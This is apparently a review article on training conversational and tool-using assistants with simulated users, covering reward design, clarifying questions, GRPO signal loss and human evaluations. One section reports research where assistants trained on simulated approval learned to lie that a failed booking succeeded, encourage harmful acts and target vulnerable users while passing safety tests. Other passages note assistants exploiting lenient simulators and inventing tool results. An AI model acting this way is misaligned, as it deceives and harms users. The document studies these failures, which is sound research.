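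In the made-up example, objections are nine percentage points too rare and all other reactions together are nine points too common, so $\delta_i$ is at least 0.18. If $\delta_i$ is exactly 0.18, the limit for four exchanges is $(4+3+2+1) \times 0.18 = 1.8$ times $R_{\max}$. The assistant's total reward is at most four times $R_{\max}$, so the simulated results could be seriously misleading.

The limit is a worst case, and the actual difference could be zero. It also applies to one fixed assistant, so a developer can't use it to predict which simulator will train a better assistant. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the limit grows with the square of the conversation's length, but this depends on rewarding every exchange. If the only reward is a score at the end, as in their own training method, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows in proportion to length.

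### Why questions may earn nothing

A clarifying question is useful if the answer improves what the assistant does next by more than the question costs. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn this into a rule for when to ask. In simplified form, the assistant should ask if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\bigl[V(\text{act after the answer})\bigr] - \text{cost} > V(\text{act now})$$

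Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a customer is equally likely to want an exchange or a refund. The assistant scores 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for asking a question. If the customer hasn't said which they want, guessing scores 0.5 on average and asking first scores 0.9. If the customer has already said, acting immediately scores 1 and asking first still scores 0.9.

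Let $q$ be the share of customers who leave out a detail the assistant needs. The average reward is $1 - 0.5q$ for an assistant that never asks and $1 - 0.1q$ for one that asks only when necessary, so learning when to ask adds $0.4q$. That is 0.20 if half the customers leave the detail out, but only 0.02 if 5% do. If every simulated customer volunteers everything, learning when to ask adds nothing, and training can only discourage questions. Without a penalty for asking, training on these customers would not push the assistant to ask more or less often.

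A simulated user who accepts too much has a similar effect. If a simulated customer is equally satisfied with the wrong action and the reward is the customer's rating, guessing always earns a reward of 1. A program that checks the final database would still mark the wrong action as a failure. Simulated users who correct every error also give the assistant less reason to ask questions. In a question-answering test where users could correct the assistant, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking often had no advantage over answering and waiting for a correction. Real users may leave instead of correcting the assistant, and they can't undo every action.

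Rewarding the assistant just for asking more questions wouldn't solve this. On a household-planning test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than always asking. Because the users in these tests were simulated, the results are better evidence that choosing questions well helps than of how real people would respond.

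Some training methods reward a question for the information it produces. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, measure how much the answer $A$ to a question $Q$ raises the model's estimate of the user's true goal $G^*$:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\bigl[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far and $L$ is the length of the goal in tokens. If the user has already explained the goal in $x$, the user's answer adds almost no information and the reward is close to zero. If the user reveals the whole goal in response to any question, even "Could you tell me more?" earns a high reward. Deng and colleagues say that the model then learns to exploit the simulator instead of asking useful questions, so they trained with a simulated user who gives task details only when the question is specific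 and relevant.

On τ-bench, their trained 1.7-billion-parameter question-asker raised the average success rate from 15.4% to 17.8% and asked 1.3 questions per task. Before training, it asked 4.2 and the success rate was 14.9%. The gain is small. Their comparison of training methods also doesn't show how much the strict user helped, because it varied only the reward. *InfoPO* (2026) uses a milder precaution. One of its simulator prompts instructs the user to be helpful and give complete information, but to ask for a more specific question if the assistant's is too vague.

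### When every attempt succeeds

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the common form of reinforcement learning described earlier, credits each attempt relative to the others at the same task. If all eight attempts succeed, every credit is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks "zero-variance prompts".

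*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives an exact result for scores of 0 or 1. If $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the training step is the contrast between successful and failed attempts, multiplied by

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

With eight attempts, this factor is 0.5 when four succeed, 0.33 when seven do, and 0 when all eight do. An easier user therefore weakens the training signal even before every attempt succeeds.

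Zhou and colleagues found a success rate of 63.6% with people and 77.8% with their most favourable simulator. If every task were equally difficult, all eight attempts would succeed in 3% of groups at the first rate and 13% at the second. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so both the 3% and the 13% would be higher in practice.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when three newer assistants play the user. At those rates, 21% to 26% of groups would give no training signal. Its success rate with human users is 63.6%, the same as in Zhou and colleagues' study, but it describes the agent as GPT-5.5, while Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier human result, some of the larger gap between simulated and human users may come from the better agent.

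A judge that scores from 0 to 10 seldom gives exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores can give a small difference as much weight as a large one. If seven conversations score 8 and one scores 9, the one that scores 9 receives a credit of +2.65 and the others receive −0.38. It would receive the same credit if it were the only success among eight attempts. When a cooperative user makes every conversation go well, the assistant can therefore learn from small quirks in the judge's scores.

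*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning system, discards tasks on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and samples more until the batch is full. This avoids wasted computation, but it can't add behaviour the simulated user lacks. If the simulated user never objects, the remaining tasks will be difficult for reasons other than the user's objections.

Standard GRPO also gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Not Every User Says It All* that a turn asking for a missing date therefore gets as much credit as one repeating a failed search. Training reinforces a useful question only if conversations that include it succeed more often than others in the group, which won't happen when the user has already supplied the date.

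### Simulated approval as the reward

If the simulated user's rating is the reward, training favours whatever that user rates highly. In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how badly this can go. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Most of the ratings came from another copy of the same model.

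In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant claimed the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted support for it, left out the dangers of a harmful act the user was considering, and agreed with extreme political views.

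Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave appropriate advice to everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Two remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, even at up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on the behaviour in the therapy setting but made the assistant look safer on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

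The experiment shows what an assistant can learn when simulated users reward harmful replies, but not how often ordinary simulators reward them. The researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable, acknowledged that one setting was unrealistic, and tested no real users. Most conversations had only one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much. The booking result is the most relevant to ordinary service dialogues, because it requires only a user who can't see what the software did.

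More recent work has found milder forms of the problem. Wang and colleagues report that prompted simulators accept incorrect answers or give away the correct one, and that assistants can learn to exploit this. The simulators can leak the correct answer because it is in their instructions. The researchers score the assistant's final answer against the correct one, so the assistant isn't rewarded just because the simulator accepts a mistake.

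A simulated user's approval can still be a useful reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, every trained assistant did better than the untrained one on a checklist of task requirements, whether the simulator or an outside judge supplied the reward. Such a checklist might not detect manipulation aimed at a few users. Phan and colleagues supplement the task reward with the simulated user's private thoughts and next message. A second model turns these into advice, and a copy of the assistant reads the advice and reassesses each token of the original reply.

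### Predicted effects and what researchers have tested

The table lists the assistant behaviour that each defect should encourage. "Not separately" means that the prompted and human-trained simulators differed in many habits at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that defect.

| Defect in the simulated user | Predicted behaviour in the assistant | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all the details at the start | Acts on incomplete requests without asking | Partly: Bao and colleagues withheld parts of users' replies during training and found no reliable benefit with standard GRPO |
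| Answers vague questions in full | Asks vague questions | Partly: Deng and colleagues describe the exploit but did not isolate it in their main comparison |
| Reacts predictably, in clear prose | Does well with the simulator it trained with and worse with other users | Yes: Suh and colleagues tested people and other simulators, and Phan and colleagues tested other simulators |
| Speaks as the assistant | Leaves work to the user and accepts rules the user invented | Not separately |
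| Accepts a wrong or unwanted result | Stops checking its work and offers easy substitutes | Partly: Wang and colleagues got better results with a human-trained simulator, which differed in other ways too |
| Rarely objects | Gives in or repeats itself when a real user objects | Not separately |
| Corrects errors a real user would miss | Relies on the user to catch its mistakes | Not separately |
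| Never gives up or leaves | Wastes the user's time with long exchanges | Not separately |
| Approves of false or harmful replies | Flatters, deceives or manipulates users | Yes, but only with simulated users: Williams and colleagues |

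## Whether assistants trained on simulated users serve real people better

Researchers who train an assistant on a simulated user often test it on the same simulated user. A good result may then mean only that the assistant has adapted to that simulated user. A few groups have tested the trained assistants on people, and their results don't all agree. The most informative experiment is by Suh and colleagues, who changed only the simulated user.

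### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter assistant, each with a different simulated user, and repeated the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter version. In the main comparison, all the simulators were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model, so differences between the trained assistants should come from how the simulated users behaved and not from how capable their underlying model was.

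Three of the four simulators were the prompted ones from the discussion of opening messages. The simplest wrote every user message, another continued from a real WildChat opening, and the third also had a random persona. The fourth was trained on human data, about 269,000 WildChat conversations, and also continued from a real opening.

The assistants were trained with GRPO. At each step, the assistant held five conversations from each of 64 starting points, so a full run of about 300 steps used roughly 100,000 conversations. Two judge models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on how well the assistant met the user's intent, how useful it was and how clearly it wrote. The reward was the average of the two judges' scores.

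### What people preferred

For the human test, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific. Each person chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, then worked on it with two unlabelled assistants. Both assistants replied to every message, side by side. The participant picked the better reply, explained the choice and continued from it. Each conversation lasted at least five turns, and at least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

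| Comparison | Share of choices won (ties count half) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plainest prompted simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the human-trained simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the human-trained simulator, against trained with the plainest prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

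People had no detectable preference for the assistant trained with the prompted simulator, though the interval allows for a slight benefit or harm. Training with the human-trained simulator had a clear but modest benefit, as people still preferred the untrained assistant's reply about two times in five.

In their comments, participants often described the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long or too literary. They liked the complete, tidy drafts from the assistant trained with the prompted simulator, but often found it stiff and heavy on bullet points. They valued the untrained assistant's brevity, although it sometimes lost track of details from earlier turns.

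Some of the advantage behind the 57.3% result in the human test may come from the conversations' openings rather than the more realistic follow-ups. The human-trained simulator's conversations began with real openings, while the plainest prompted simulator wrote its own. Human tests of the assistants trained with the two better prompted simulators would have helped separate the two causes, but Suh and colleagues tested those assistants only with automatic methods.

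### Replies to real WildChat users

One of those methods used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant receives a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three judge models that took no part in the training then check the reply against about 11 requirements written for that conversation, and the majority decides.

| How the 3-billion-parameter assistant was trained | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
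|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.1% | not applicable |
| Plainest prompted simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Prompted simulator with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Prompted simulator with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Human-trained simulator with real openings | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversation histories, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Using real openings added 3.0 points to the share of requirements met. Keeping those openings but replacing the prompted simulator's follow-ups with the human-trained simulator's added another 4.9 points. By this measure, the openings account for a bit more than a third of the difference between the two trained assistants that people compared, and the later messages for the rest. The 1.5-billion-parameter assistants ranked in the same order, from 33.5% of requirements met by the untrained assistant to 42.9% by the one trained with the human-trained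 simulator.

The advantages over the untrained assistant were smaller with people than on WildBench. The figure fell from 55.4% to 50.6% for the plainest prompted simulator and from 68.4% to 58.1% for the human-trained one. A straight line through these two cases would put the persona simulator at about 54% with people, which a study of this size could easily fail to distinguish from 50%. This estimate is rough, but it is a reason not to assume that the null result for the plainest prompted simulator applies to all prompted simulators.

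The last row of the table weakens the case for using a simulator at all, because it shows an assistant trained without one. Suh and colleagues took real WildChat conversations, had the assistant write only the next reply at each point, and rewarded it using the same judges. It won between 57.3% and 63.0% of comparisons against the three assistants trained with prompted simulators, and was level with the one trained with the human-trained simulator (49.3%).

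WildBench favours training without a simulator, because it tests what that assistant practised, which is writing one reply to a real conversation. The test also doesn't measure whether a question helps two turns later. In conversations with simulated users, the assistant from the human-trained simulator scored higher, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. But no real users tried the assistant trained without a simulator. A developer who has suitable logs should therefore include this simpler method in any comparison, since a prompted simulator may cost more and produce a worse assistant.

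### Larger gains in open-ended tasks

The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing, where the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator met 12.9 points more of the WildBench requirements than the assistant trained with the plainest prompted simulator. The difference was 11.8 points in role playing and 10.2 in editing. In maths and coding, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

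Suh and colleagues suggest that the quality of a maths or coding reply depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, while the quality of a story depends on what the user wants from it. A second analysis, which sorted the requirements by what they tested, supports this. The assistant trained with the human-trained simulator improved most in neutrality and cultural sensitivity, specific detail and clarity. Its numerical accuracy, code correctness and adherence to length and format didn't change significantly.

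The human test used only writing tasks, which had shown some of the largest differences on WildBench. So the test's 57.3% result probably overstates what a developer would gain across all the tasks people give an assistant.

### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from using a stronger model as the prompted simulator. In their best prompted design, which used real openings and personas, they replaced Qwen2.5-14B with the newer Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The trained assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the WildBench requirements, respectively, compared with 57.7% for the original. But in a direct comparison between the two newer simulators, the assistant trained with the larger one won 53.3% of the time, give or take 2.7 points, so size may help a little.

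Increasing the size of the human-trained simulator helped more. Assistants trained with its 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. The step from 7 to 14 billion made no reliable difference, but the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator 56.8% of the time.

Suh and colleagues think that a stronger prompted model writes more fluently without becoming more like a user, while a larger human-trained model learns the variety of real messages more accurately. Perplexity on unseen user messages fell from 4.85 for the smallest human-trained simulator to 4.01 for the largest, which fits the second half of this explanation.

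Only some kinds of realism went with better assistants, however. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of realism with the WildBench results. Simulators whose messages were closer to people's in meaning and length, and which ended conversations at more realistic points, tended to produce better assistants. Matching people's average word length or use of capitals showed no such pattern. With so few simulators, some of these patterns could be due to chance.

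### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulator. They added a fifth simulator that had not been used to train any of the assistants. It was trained on a later release of WildChat, with different ChatGPT models and no overlap in dates. The table shows the average score from the judges used in training, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Each column is an assistant, named after the simulator used to train it.

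| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Plainest prompted | Prompted, real openings | Prompted, openings and personas | Human-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainest prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Prompted, openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Human-trained | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
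| Human-trained, later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because a cooperative simulated user makes it easier for any assistant to score well. When tested with the plainest prompted simulator, the four trained assistants score nearly the same. When tested with the simulator trained on later data, the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator scores 6.0 points above the next best and 9.8 points above the assistant trained with the plainest prompted simulator. A developer who tested only with the plainest simulator would conclude that the choice of simulator for training hardly mattered.

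Suh and colleagues propose tests of this kind as a cheap substitute for tests with people. The ranking supports this use, since people also preferred the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator to the one trained with the plainest prompted simulator. But the size of the gains is misleading, because training with the plainest prompted simulator raised the score by 12 points even when the human-trained simulator played the user in the test, while people noticed no improvement.

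The judges probably explain part of that gap. The same models had supplied the reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce what they score highly, such as the thorough, tidily structured drafts that participants found stiff. A cross-simulator test would be more convincing if it kept the simulator realistic and also changed the judges.

### The gap in longer conversations

The difference between the assistants also depended on the length of the conversation. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator to the one trained with the prompted simulator that used real openings. When that prompted simulator played the user, both assistants scored about the same in long conversations as in short ones. When the human-trained simulator played the user, both scored lower in longer conversations, and the scores of the assistant trained with the prompted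 simulator fell much faster.

The researchers compare this to how errors build up when a trained system meets situations it hasn't practised. If an assistant misreads a user's vague second message, its reply doesn't address what the user meant, which makes the third message harder to handle, and so on.

Both assistants may also have scored lower in longer conversations because the measure averages conversations by length, and the longer ones may have started with harder requests. This explains less easily why one assistant's score fell faster. With people, the advantage of the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator also tended to grow over the turns, but there were too few choices at each turn to be sure.

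### A precedent from 2005

The same asymmetry appeared long before language models played users. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained flight-booking systems with three statistical models of a user, all built from a collection of 697 real dialogues. The simplest, a bigram model, based each user response only on the system's last action. Another allowed only plausible pairs of action and response, and the most elaborate also gave the user a simple goal and memory.

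The booking system had to obtain and confirm four facts about the customer's trip: origin, destination, date and time. It earned 25 points for each fact obtained and 25 more for each one confirmed, and lost a point for every action. When the bigram model simulated the user in both training and testing, the learned strategy scored 129.9, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system. The same strategy scored 62.9 when tested with the most elaborate user model. Strategies learned from the two better models still did well when tested with the bigram model.

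Schatzmann and colleagues showed that a strategy could be overfitted to its simulated user. They didn't test the strategies on people, so they didn't show that the elaborate model was close enough to a real user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* includes a test with people for one pair of simulators.

A later paper, Ai, Tetreault and Litman's *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, suggests that greater realism is not always better. The researchers had only 130 dialogues between 26 students and a physics tutoring system. They built one simulated student that gave right and wrong answers, confidently or hesitantly, as often as real students did in the same circumstances. Another gave each of these four kinds of answer equally often. The tutor was learning when to give strong feedback to make students more certain of their answers.

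Under one choice of reward, the tutor trained with the less realistic student met the target for certainty in 390 of 500 test dialogues, compared with 222 for the tutor trained with the realistic student. The realistic student played the test user in both cases, so the better tutor had no advantage from being tested with the student it had trained with. Ai and colleagues suspect that the realistic student seldom produced situations that were rare in the small original collection, so its tutor got too little practice with them. A student that chose answers completely at random didn't work either, because it sent the tutor deep into corrections that real students rarely needed. Under some other rewards and measures, the tutors trained with the three students did not differ significantly.

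The personas in the recent experiment may have helped for a similar reason. Fewer than one in five real users may be impatient, but an assistant trained on many conversations with impatient simulated users should be able to respond well to a real one.

### Limits of the main experiment

Each combination of simulator and assistant size had one training run. The confidence intervals therefore cover chance differences between participants or conversations, but not between training runs. A second run with the same simulator might produce a somewhat better or worse assistant. The results followed the same order at two assistant sizes, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the human test compared only the 3-billion-parameter versions.

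Those assistants are also much smaller than the ones most people use. A stronger assistant may already handle vague and awkward messages well, which would leave less for a realistic simulator to teach. But it might also find and exploit a simulator's quirks more quickly, which would make realism more important. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The side-by-side format also affects what the 58.1% means. Each new message followed whichever reply the participant had preferred, so each assistant was often continuing a conversation that the other had partly written. The figure therefore measures which reply people preferred at each turn, and doesn't establish which assistant, used alone, would produce a better essay or take less time. A clarifying question could also look weak next to a complete draft, even if the participant's answer would have improved the next draft.

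Suh and colleagues add that the human-trained simulator can become unrealistic during training, because it learned how people respond to ChatGPT and the assistant gradually replies less like ChatGPT. Their work covers only English and general chat, not tasks in which the assistant uses software tools or follows a shop's rules.

### CollabLLM

A prompted simulator did help people in an earlier experiment. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the user. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to write in the same vague, low-effort style that Suh and colleagues later used. For writing tasks, the prompt also included a finished article as the user's private goal, so the simulator could compare each draft with it.

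What distinguishes the method is how it rewards a reply. Wu and colleagues simulate what happens after each candidate reply and score the extended conversation. In the notation used for the basic loop, the reward for reply $v_t$ is

$$\text{MR}(v_t) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\bigl[R(C_{t-1}, u_t, v_t, F)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is a possible continuation and $R$ is a score for the whole exchange. In practice, they average the scores of three continuations of up to two more turns each. $R$ is the sum of a measure of task success, such as similarity to the goal article, and a judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was, minus a penalty for text the user has to read or write.

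In one coding example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The trained assistant asks how the function should work. A judge scoring only the immediate reply prefers the finished but wrong code. Taking later turns into account reverses the preference, because the question leads to a correct function.

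Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one unlabelled assistant, over at least eight turns. The assistant was the trained model, the untrained model, or the untrained model instructed to ask questions and make suggestions.

User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant. Of the people who used it, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. They also spent 10.4% less time than users of the untrained model and 15.6% less than users of a model instructed to ask questions. The instructed model often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it kept repeating them. Another participant wrote of the untrained model, "The AI just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

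The trained assistant also sometimes asked for clarification it didn't need. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% before training. But it also failed to answer directly on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%.

These results show that the whole method helped, but not that the prompted simulator was a good stand-in for people. Much of the initial training data consisted of the best-scoring replies by GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one being trained. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating GPT-4o. A version trained on GPT-4o's replies without the simulated user would have helped separate that effect from the simulator's.

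### Learning to ask about missing details

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask the user about a picture before an image generator drew it. They used a language model to split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, then hid between 1 and 15 details from each description and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played the user. It had the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asked.

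During training, the assistant could ask as many questions as there were hidden details. It then wrote a final description $y$, and its reward was the share of hidden details that $y$ contained:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi_i(y)$$

Here $k$ is the number of hidden details, and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if a judge model finds detail $i$ in the description and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way on just 290 requests.

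With simulated users who answered every question, training raised the share of hidden details the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant had to write the description without asking anything, the share barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.6%, so the gain came from asking better questions.

The researchers preregistered the human test, meaning they recorded their plan in advance. It included 76 people and 456 rounds, half with the trained assistant and half with the untrained one. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image, and answered questions until they chose to stop or reached 15.

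People answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. The questions and answers also improved the image more with the trained assistant. M R and colleagues scored each image's similarity to the photograph using an embedding model, which turns images into lists of numbers that can be compared. The final image scored higher than one made from the original request by an average of 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one. Both gains are small on a scale where identical images score 1, and the researchers acknowledge that a better score need not mean a more satisfied user.

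Each question from the trained assistant was about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. A round with the trained assistant had about 267 words of dialogue, compared with 195. Training had limited the number of questions but not their length, which probably encouraged the assistant to put more into each one.

The simulated users didn't predict when real people would stop. M R and colleagues had also trained an assistant with impatient simulated users, whose patience ran out at random regardless of what the assistant asked. With impatient users, this assistant did no better than the one trained with patient users (it recovered 65.9% of the details, against 69.1%), so the researchers used the patient-trained assistant in the human test. They suspect real people stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough, but tiredness from the longer questions could also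 explain it.

### What could explain the different results

The experiments disagree only about whether training with a prompted simulator helps people at all. Wu and colleagues and M R and colleagues both compared an assistant trained on simulated users with assistants without that training. Neither group tried a human-trained simulator, so their results are compatible with the finding that one would have worked better.

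People preferred one trained assistant to its untrained version, but had no preference between the other and its untrained version. The simulator's instructions can't fully explain this difference, because Suh and colleagues took their prompt from *CollabLLM*. They also used the same three kinds of writing task in their human test.

The reward is a more likely cause. Suh and colleagues gave each conversation a general helpfulness score, which an assistant can raise with longer, tidier replies. In *CollabLLM*, a reply got a higher reward if it brought the next drafts closer to a known goal and gave the user less to read. The image assistant could get a high reward only by finding out what the user hadn't said. These two rewards are harder to raise with polish alone, although both still depend partly on judge models.

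The simulated user also needs to be realistic in whatever respect the reward depends on. For the image task, the simulator mainly had to withhold details until asked, and it had a full description to draw on and strict instructions not to volunteer anything. It hardly mattered whether its answers sounded like a person's. In general chat, the assistant has to handle vague requests, changes of mind and dissatisfaction with a draft, and a simulator prompted with only a one-sentence intent has to improvise all of these.

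The training tasks may have contributed too. Wu and colleagues trained on document writing, coding and maths, and tested on document writing. Suh and colleagues trained on the full range of WildChat requests but tested only on writing, so less of the training was relevant. Their assistant was also less than half the size of Wu and colleagues' and was not trained on GPT-4o replies.

No experiment has varied the simulator and the reward together, so it is uncertain how much each of these causes matters. The reward and the fit between simulator and task seem most important to get right, since a developer can choose both. A prompted simulator that reliably withholds the right information may be enough for a narrow task with a checkable result. For open-ended conversation, the evidence favours a human-trained simulator or direct training on real conversation histories.

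## Whether difficult simulated users train better tool-using assistants

Simulated users may need to be difficult even for narrow tasks with checkable results, such as booking trains or processing returns. Many developers expect an assistant to serve rude, terse or confused customers better if it has practised with them than if it has only met helpful ones. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* compares this to domain randomisation in robotics, where a robot trains in many randomly altered simulations so that it is better prepared for the real world. In the paper's user study, fine-tuning on dialogues with varied, less cooperative personas raised task success with real people by 23% over default baselines.

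Very difficult users could also harm training. They make it more likely that every attempt at a task fails, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. If difficulty varies randomly between attempts, it can also determine which ones succeed, so the assistant gets credit for luck.

### Four kinds of difficult customer

Shim and colleagues drew four difficult user behaviours from marketing research on customers and from real conversations with chatbots. They added each one to the same cooperative simulator, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

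Some simulated customers make impossible requests. To create these, a language model reads the customer's goal and the list of tools, then writes three extra requests that the tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. The assistant should decline them and carry on with the rest of the task.

Shim and colleagues simulate customers who digress. Each customer message includes an unrelated remark or question based on a randomly chosen persona. For example, a customer booking a train might ask which city to visit first in North America. Another model checks whether the assistant responded to the digression, and if it didn't, the customer complains about being ignored.

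Impatient customers respond to reported failures and delays by insulting the assistant, threatening legal action or bad publicity, or demanding that it hurry up. After the first outburst, they stay cynical for the rest of the conversation.

The last group sends incomplete messages. Sometimes a model rewrites the message in the style of five very short ones from real chat logs, so a request to reserve a train for two people becomes "Book train, 2". At other times the software cuts the message off partway, as if the customer had pressed send too soon. The goal tracker then marks the missing part as unsent, so the customer supplies it later.

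All four types of customer are unpleasant or laborious to serve, but they eventually give every fact the task needs. An assistant that waits long enough will therefore get the information without asking a good question.

### How much assistants lose

Shim and colleagues tested five assistants on 157 τ-bench tasks and on 89 tasks based on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking trains, taxis, restaurants and hotels. Each assistant attempted every task four times and had at most 30 steps, counting both tool calls and messages. The table gives the success rates on the MultiWOZ tasks.

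| Assistant | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3% | 47.2% | 27.2% | 41.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6% | 16.9% | 9.8% | 26.7% | 14.7% |

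GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the five models, lost between 2.0 and 4.5 points on MultiWOZ and between 0.1 and 6.0 points on τ-bench. It had more trouble with two behaviours at once, and its success rate on MultiWOZ fell to 76.1% when customers both digressed and sent incomplete messages. When Shim and colleagues described those two behaviours in the simulator's prompt without using the extra software, the rate fell only to 87.6%. A developer who asks for a difficult user in the prompt may therefore get a fairly easy one.

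When users made impossible requests, several assistants failed by repeatedly looking up the same tool instructions, while Qwen3-235B more often made up results for tools it had not called. Incomplete messages led assistants to invent tool settings on MultiWOZ, where they had to look up the tool instructions, but almost never on τ-bench, where the prompt contained them.

Impatient customers made the assistants apologise more. On MultiWOZ, apologies rose from 3% to 25% of Qwen3-30B's messages. These apologies used up steps and gave customers more time to get angry. Digressing customers' complaints also used up steps, so part of the loss comes from the 30-step limit. Raising the limit to 50 improved Qwen3-30B's result with digressing customers from 27.2% to 34.6%, still well below the 47.8% it reached with cooperative ones.

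Shim and colleagues also removed the option to transfer the customer to a human. In an earlier trial of 240 τ-bench conversations per type of customer, GPT-4.1-mini had transferred 17 cooperative customers, 58 with impossible requests and 87 impatient ones. Removing the option makes the comparison cleaner, but a real company might want its assistant to transfer an angry customer.

An angry tone seems to matter less than an unclear request. *ECom-Bench* (2025) varied a simulated shopper's mood, patience and clarity separately. The assistant, GPT-4o, succeeded in 58.3% of attempts when the shopper was calm, patient and clear. Anger alone lowered this to 55.0%, impatience to 48.1% and vagueness to 45.0%. The comparison used only 20 tasks, chosen because the shopper's persona affected the results on them, so the three-point effect of anger could easily be chance.

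### Copying good replies to difficult customers

These losses show that difficult customers are harder to serve, but not whether training with them helps. To test that, Shim and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 1,308 successful MultiWOZ dialogues in which GPT-4.1-mini served a cooperative customer. Before training, the small models mostly succeeded less than 4% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded more than 90% of the time with cooperative customers, but improved less with difficult customers, especially those who made impossible requests or sent incomplete messages.

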